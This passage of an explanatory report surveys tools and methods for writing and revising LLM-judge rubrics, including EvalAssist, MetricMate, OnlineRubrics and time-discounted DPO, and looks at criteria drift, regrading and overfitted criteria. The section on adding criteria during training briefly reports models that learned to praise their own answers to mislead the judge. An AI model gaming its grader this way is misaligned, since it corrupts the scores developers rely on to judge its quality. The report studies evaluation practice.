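The researchers recommend that users refine their criteria on a small, varied sample before the judge grades everything. They also suggest that users check similar outputs again after a disagreement with the judge leads to a revision. They did not test either recommendation.

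Several of the same researchers then built EvalAssist. The user writes a criterion with a set of possible verdicts, such as "yes" and "no". They then enter a few outputs and can record the verdict they expect for each. An LLM judge gives its verdicts with explanations, and the tool shows where they differ from the user's. The user can then revise the criterion and run the judge again. Once satisfied, they export the criterion and apply it to the full dataset. In a second mode, the judge compares outputs in pairs and ranks them.

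*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with 15 practitioners at IBM. The practitioners judged whether an invitation to an office Christmas party was inclusive, which summary of an article was good, and whether a chatbot's answer was faithful to a document. They each did every task in both of the tool's modes and stopped when they were satisfied with their criteria.

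When people judged outputs one at a time, their most common revisions were making the criterion more specific (37%) and switching to another judge model (18%). For example, one participant added that an inclusive email should use words like "holiday" and "festive". Others reduced a three-level scale to "yes" and "no", or listed things an output must not contain.

These percentages come from few revisions. The participants ran 131 evaluations across 90 tasks, so if they ran at least one per task, they reran the judge at most 41 times. In at least 49 tasks, they were satisfied after a single run.

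People's criteria still differed widely after revision. Some participants wanted the party invitation to mention every culture's holidays, while others wanted it to mention none. One took inclusiveness to mean affordability and checked that gifts cost no more than $40. With a more precise criterion, the judge can apply one person's meaning of "inclusive", but a company would still have to choose among these meanings.

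### Criteria that fit only the outputs shown

Ashktorab and colleagues found that people consistently tended to make their criteria more specific to match the judge's verdicts, until the criteria worked for one article's summaries but not for other articles' summaries. One participant's criterion for a good summary was that it described a dress worn by Vivien Leigh and gave the price and date. This suited an article about the auction of a costume from *Gone with the Wind*, but a perfect summary of any other article would fail it.

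A person who sees only a few outputs can write criteria that closely match their own verdicts just by describing those outputs. Suppose a manager has four refund replies, and only the two she likes promise the money on 14 March. The criterion "mentions 14 March" matches all four of her verdicts. The criterion "gives the correct refund date" may match only three, because the judge doesn't know the correct date for one of the customers. The first criterion would then have higher agreement, even though it wouldn't help in judging replies to customers with other refund dates.

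The researchers noticed the problem by reading the criteria and did not measure how the criteria performed on other articles. They recommend showing users several different articles while they write criteria. Some users made the opposite mistake and left the criterion so general, as in "Which is the best summary?", that the judge had to interpret it.

Agreement between a person and the judge can also rise because the person changes their mind. Some participants revised the verdicts they had expected after reading the judge's explanations. One said the judge had applied the participant's own criterion more accurately than they had and exposed gaps in a quick assessment. That may be a real correction, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict would raise agreement just as much. A tool could keep the person's first verdicts and report the judge's agreement with those as well.

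People revised less when the judge compared outputs in pairs, running 0.72 fewer evaluations per task on average. This may be because a criterion for comparing pairs was only a short description, with no scale to adjust. Seven participants preferred judging outputs one at a time, four preferred pairs, and the rest said it depended on the task. One who preferred single outputs pointed out that a ranking has a winner even if every output is bad.

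### Varied outputs and written reasons

Newer tools show people a wider range of outputs to keep their criteria from being too narrow. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which the user drags outputs into groups, such as good and bad, and a language model suggests criteria that distinguish the groups. The user then divides each criterion into smaller checks, such as "uses a greeting" for "friendly". For each check, the tool shows some outputs that pass and some that fail. The user can rewrite the check or correct a verdict, and the corrected verdicts become examples in the judge's instructions.

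To design the tool, the researchers had six people write criteria for a hospital chatbot after reading 50 of its replies to patients. One participant objected to a reply that contained the phrase "it sucks" but couldn't say what rule it broke. Another wanted the chatbot to skip sympathetic small talk, but two others valued it as empathy, a disagreement similar to the one among caregivers about warmth. Participants could usually pick out a bad reply more easily than they could explain what was wrong with it, so grouping replies before writing criteria may suit them.

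MetricMate's method of choosing examples may limit their variety. Its published algorithm measures how far each output is from the criterion in meaning, sorts the outputs by that distance, and starts a new group wherever there is a large gap. A cold reply and a gushing one could be equally far from "warm" and end up in the same group. The researchers had not yet run a user study when they published the paper, so it has no evidence that the resulting criteria work on new outputs.

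*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts instead from experts' reasons, given in comments they have written beside particular passages. A program drafts a rubric from some of the comments, uses it to predict what the expert would say about a passage, and compares the prediction with the real comment. It then revises the rubric and repeats the process. Each criterion includes the circumstances in which it applies, so an apology can matter when a refund is late but not when a customer asks about opening hours.

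People can also find faults in a rubric by trying it out. In *iRULER* (2026), participants applied their own rubrics to samples of writing, found logical flaws in the rubrics, and made their descriptions of the score levels more precise. Some apparent criteria drift may be this kind of repair, in which the person's standard stays the same and they revise the wording to express it better.

The most direct test on unseen judgements inferred the weights people give their criteria, not the criteria themselves. Pan and colleagues, who built TradeoffBench, used choices from 80 people in MultiPref. They took each person's first one, two, four or eight choices between answers with conflicting strengths. The method starts with every possible set of weights and removes those that contradict a choice. In the refund example, a manager who prefers reply A to reply B must give empathy a weight above 0.5.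 A second choice might show that the weight is below 0.7. If a third choice requires a weight below 0.4, no fixed weight fits all three. She may have changed her mind or chosen inconsistently, or she may not be adding up scores.

The researchers checked the inferred weights on 4,847 later judgements. Some of the verdicts based on these weights contradicted the person's own choice, and the researchers conclude that weights inferred this way still need a separate check before anyone relies on them. The test also gave everyone the same three criteria, so it can't show whether a criterion someone adds after reading several outputs would still matter to them when judging later ones.

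### Adding criteria while a model trains

Fixed criteria cause a further problem when developers use an LLM judge's rubric scores to train a model, because the model learns to satisfy whatever the rubric lists. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which models learned to praise their own answers, for example by stating that the advice that followed was the most relevant, and this often misled the judge. A rubric's author is unlikely to think of banning self-praise before any model has done it.

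Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for new criteria throughout training:

1. The current model writes eight answers to a prompt that already has a rubric. A comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step, writes another eight.
2. A language model compares the answers in eight pairs. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights.
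3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. An LLM judge marks each of the current model's answers as meeting or failing every criterion, old and new.
5. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, and the process starts again with the next prompts.

As in LifeSearch, an answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about acid. Comparing the answers can reveal this difference, so that the more useful one is rewarded.

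The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts with human-written rubrics and compared three versions of the training. The first used only the human criteria, the second added criteria drawn from single answers, and the third added criteria drawn from pairs of answers. The table gives results in per cent. In the last column, the comparison model is the model from the previous step.

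| Test | Human criteria only | Plus criteria from single answers | Plus criteria from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written rubrics, general prompts | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Human-written rubrics, expert prompts | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval, wins against a reference model | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

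The first two rows are the most informative about changing criteria, because their test prompts were not used in training and their rubrics contained only human-written criteria. The added criteria therefore improved the model by a fixed standard. However, the gains were small, and most of them also appeared when the new criteria came from single answers. Comparing pairs of answers made a bigger difference on AlpacaEval, but adjusting for length reduced the gain over human criteria alone from 8.6 points to 2.4, so much of it may have come from longer answers.

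Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add criteria. If the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, the error in each training step is at most

a constant × the total weight of the missing criteria

Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the result assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true set, so it doesn't cover a new criterion that rewards something people don't want.

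The method looks for differences between answers, so it misses flaws that all the answers share. If every refund reply fails to mention that the customer must send a receipt, no pair will differ on that point. The instructions also forbid the language model to use its own knowledge to add criteria that aren't based on one of the answers. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, so they are likely to share many of its tendencies.

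In the experiment, people wrote the original rubrics in advance, and a language model wrote all the later criteria. Nobody checked whether those people would have accepted the additions. The result supports adding criteria when a model's outputs change, but it provides little evidence about human criteria drift, which the experiment did not test.

### Giving older preferences less weight

Many developers train models directly on people's choices between answers, without a written rubric. A dataset collected over two years may contain choices that people would no longer make. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), weights old and new choices equally. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called NS-DPO that gives older choices less weight.

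The developer first records when each choice was made, as a time step t. If the model is for use at time T, a choice from time t gets the weight

γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest choices have a weight of 1. With γ at 0.95, a choice from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much, and one from 50 steps earlier counts about 8% as much. Training then proceeds as in ordinary DPO. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model, but old choices have less influence on each adjustment.

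Suppose people make the same number of choices in each of 100 steps and their preferences change at step 81. Only 20% of the data reflects the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. With γ at 0.95, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, so the model mostly learns the new preferences.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, with three kinds of simulated drift. In the first test, a program that predicts human preferences labelled the earlier choices, and a different program labelled the later ones. In the second, the labels switched from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones, either suddenly or gradually. The third used real survey answers from people in different countries and moved step by step from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones.

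NS-DPO predicted the new preferences better than the ordinary methods, by as much as 20%, when the switch came late and affected most of the choices. In the survey test, it was right more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for the others. Giving the model the date of each choice, without changing the weights, hardly helped. When preferences did not change at all, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

No individual changed their mind in any of these tests. Even the survey data compared different people in different countries, and the researchers simulated change over time by blending their answers. The largest gains came from extreme cases where 90% or more of the choices could reverse. Arena's voters, by contrast, rejected more answers in 2024 but showed no trend in how often they preferred the stronger model. DPO learns only from which answer people prefer, so if people have only raised their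 threshold for accepting an answer, their old choices are still correct and discounting them wastes data.

Choosing γ is also difficult. In the test with helpfulness and safety, the researchers calculated it from the date of the sudden switch, which a developer would rarely know. They used 0.95 in all the other Llama 2 tests, and in a small artificial problem, values from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy. So the method may tolerate a rough guess, but the test with a known switch date makes it look easier to use than it is.

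Allowing for drift also weakens the mathematical guarantees. For methods that assume fixed preferences, the guaranteed limit on error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so four times as much data halves it. The limit for NS-DPO shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. These are worst-case limits for a simplified model, and the experiments without drift showed no such loss.

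Giving older preferences less weight could do harm if preferences depend on the situation. If most of a company's furious customers wrote in January, their preference for warm replies would count for little by December, even though the next furious customer would also want one. Recording the situation as well as the date would let the developer distinguish an outdated preference from one that still holds in a situation that hasn't come up recently.

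### Whether revised criteria excuse the model

The main objection to all these methods is that people who revise their criteria after seeing a model's outputs may loosen them to fit whatever the model tends to do. The EvalGen users who decided that only most entities had to be proper nouns did so after seeing the model's outputs. A manager who reads hundreds of replies that promise a refund "soon" might similarly stop insisting on a date. The model would then pass because the rubric had been changed to match what it already does.

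The danger is greater if developers train the model on the revised rubric, because training then does less to improve the model on the point that people gave up. OnlineRubrics avoids the simplest form of this problem because it only adds criteria and never relaxes the human ones, whereas the tools for people let users relax their criteria.

Some relaxed criteria should have been dropped, however. If a 60-word limit rejects replies whose instructions need 100 words, removing it corrects the rubric. The company can't tell from the outputs whether a change corrects the rubric or excuses poor replies, because the outputs prompted the change in both cases. It needs a reason that doesn't depend on the model, such as evidence that customers who get no date write in again.

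Revised criteria also make scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose that in January 40% of a model's refund replies give an exact date and another 30% give a vague one, such as "later this week". The manager then decides to accept vague dates. In March, a new version gives an exact date in 45% of replies and a vague one in 20%. The share of acceptable replies appears to rise from 40% to 65%, but it falls from 70% to 65% if vague dates are accepted in both months.

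| Criterion | January model | March model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an exact date | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Gives any indication of when | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

A report that used the criterion in force each month would show a rise from 40% to 65%. But the model has become worse under the new criterion and has improved by only 5 points under the old one.

### Versions, regrading and fixed requirements

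If the company kept a dated copy of each version of the rubric, it could at least see that 40% and 65% are not comparable. One participant in the MetricMate study wanted versions to test different priorities, and under the international guidance on automated evaluation, evaluators should record their changes. Each copy should also include the name of the judge model and any examples in the judge's instructions. EvalAssist's users often switched judges, and a new judge can change the scores even if the rubric stays the same. None of these studies tested whether keeping versions leads to better decisions.

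To make the scores comparable, the company has to regrade the January outputs with the March criterion, as in the table. An LLM judge can do this quickly if the company has saved the outputs. People are slower, but they could regrade a sample. Repeated control items and answers from frozen models would also make the scores comparable if graders scored them under both versions. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues recommend a limited form of regrading, but no study of these tools compared people who regraded with people who didn't.

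*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) uses a related check to choose criteria. A program proposes criteria from a user's history and keeps only those that a large enough share of the past items satisfy. Suppose the required share is 80% and a manager has ten saved replies, of which nine name a date and six apologise. The program would keep naming a date as a criterion and drop apologising. This guards against criteria that fit only one or two items, but it would also reject a standard the manager adopted last week, since her older replies were not written to meet it.

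More studies have used held-out examples, which nobody looks at while revising the criteria. OnlineRubrics improved scores on prompts not used in training, and Pan and colleagues checked inferred weights against later choices. The published studies of EvaluLLM, EvalAssist and MetricMate did not test people's revised criteria in this way. A team could do so by having users revise a rubric using half the outputs, then grade the other half without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team could then check whether the revised rubric predicts those grades better than the original rubric does.

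That test would detect the criterion about Vivien Leigh's dress if the other half included different articles. It might not detect an excuse, because held-out outputs from the same model share its habits. Replies from another model or from experienced staff would reveal more. If staff routinely give exact dates, the manager would see that she had lowered her standard to suit the model. *Rubricon* (2026) automates a similar check for rubrics written by a language model. It generates responses designed to satisfy the current rubric, looks for faults in them, and turns those faults into new criteria. It also removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can meet.

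Another approach is to fix some requirements before anyone sees an output, as in the staged workflow that Szymanski and colleagues proposed but have not tested in practice. The training experiments come closest to a test. In one, Rezaei and colleagues added the same general requirements to every prompt's rubric. Compared with using the human criteria alone, this lowered the score on general prompts from 61.0% to 59.4% and raised it on expert prompts from 39.2% to 39.7%. The general requirements therefore did little to improve the model, but Rezaei and colleagues did not test whether fixed requirements stop people from excusing a fault.

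Adding new criteria may weaken a requirement even if it stays in the rubric. Suppose a rubric's only criterion is "gives the correct refund date", with a weight of 9, and later revisions add criteria about tone and layout with a combined weight of 9. A reply with the wrong date would have scored 0 before the revisions but could score 50% after them, even though the original criterion is unchanged. Making the correct date a minimum requirement, outside the weighted sum, would prevent this.
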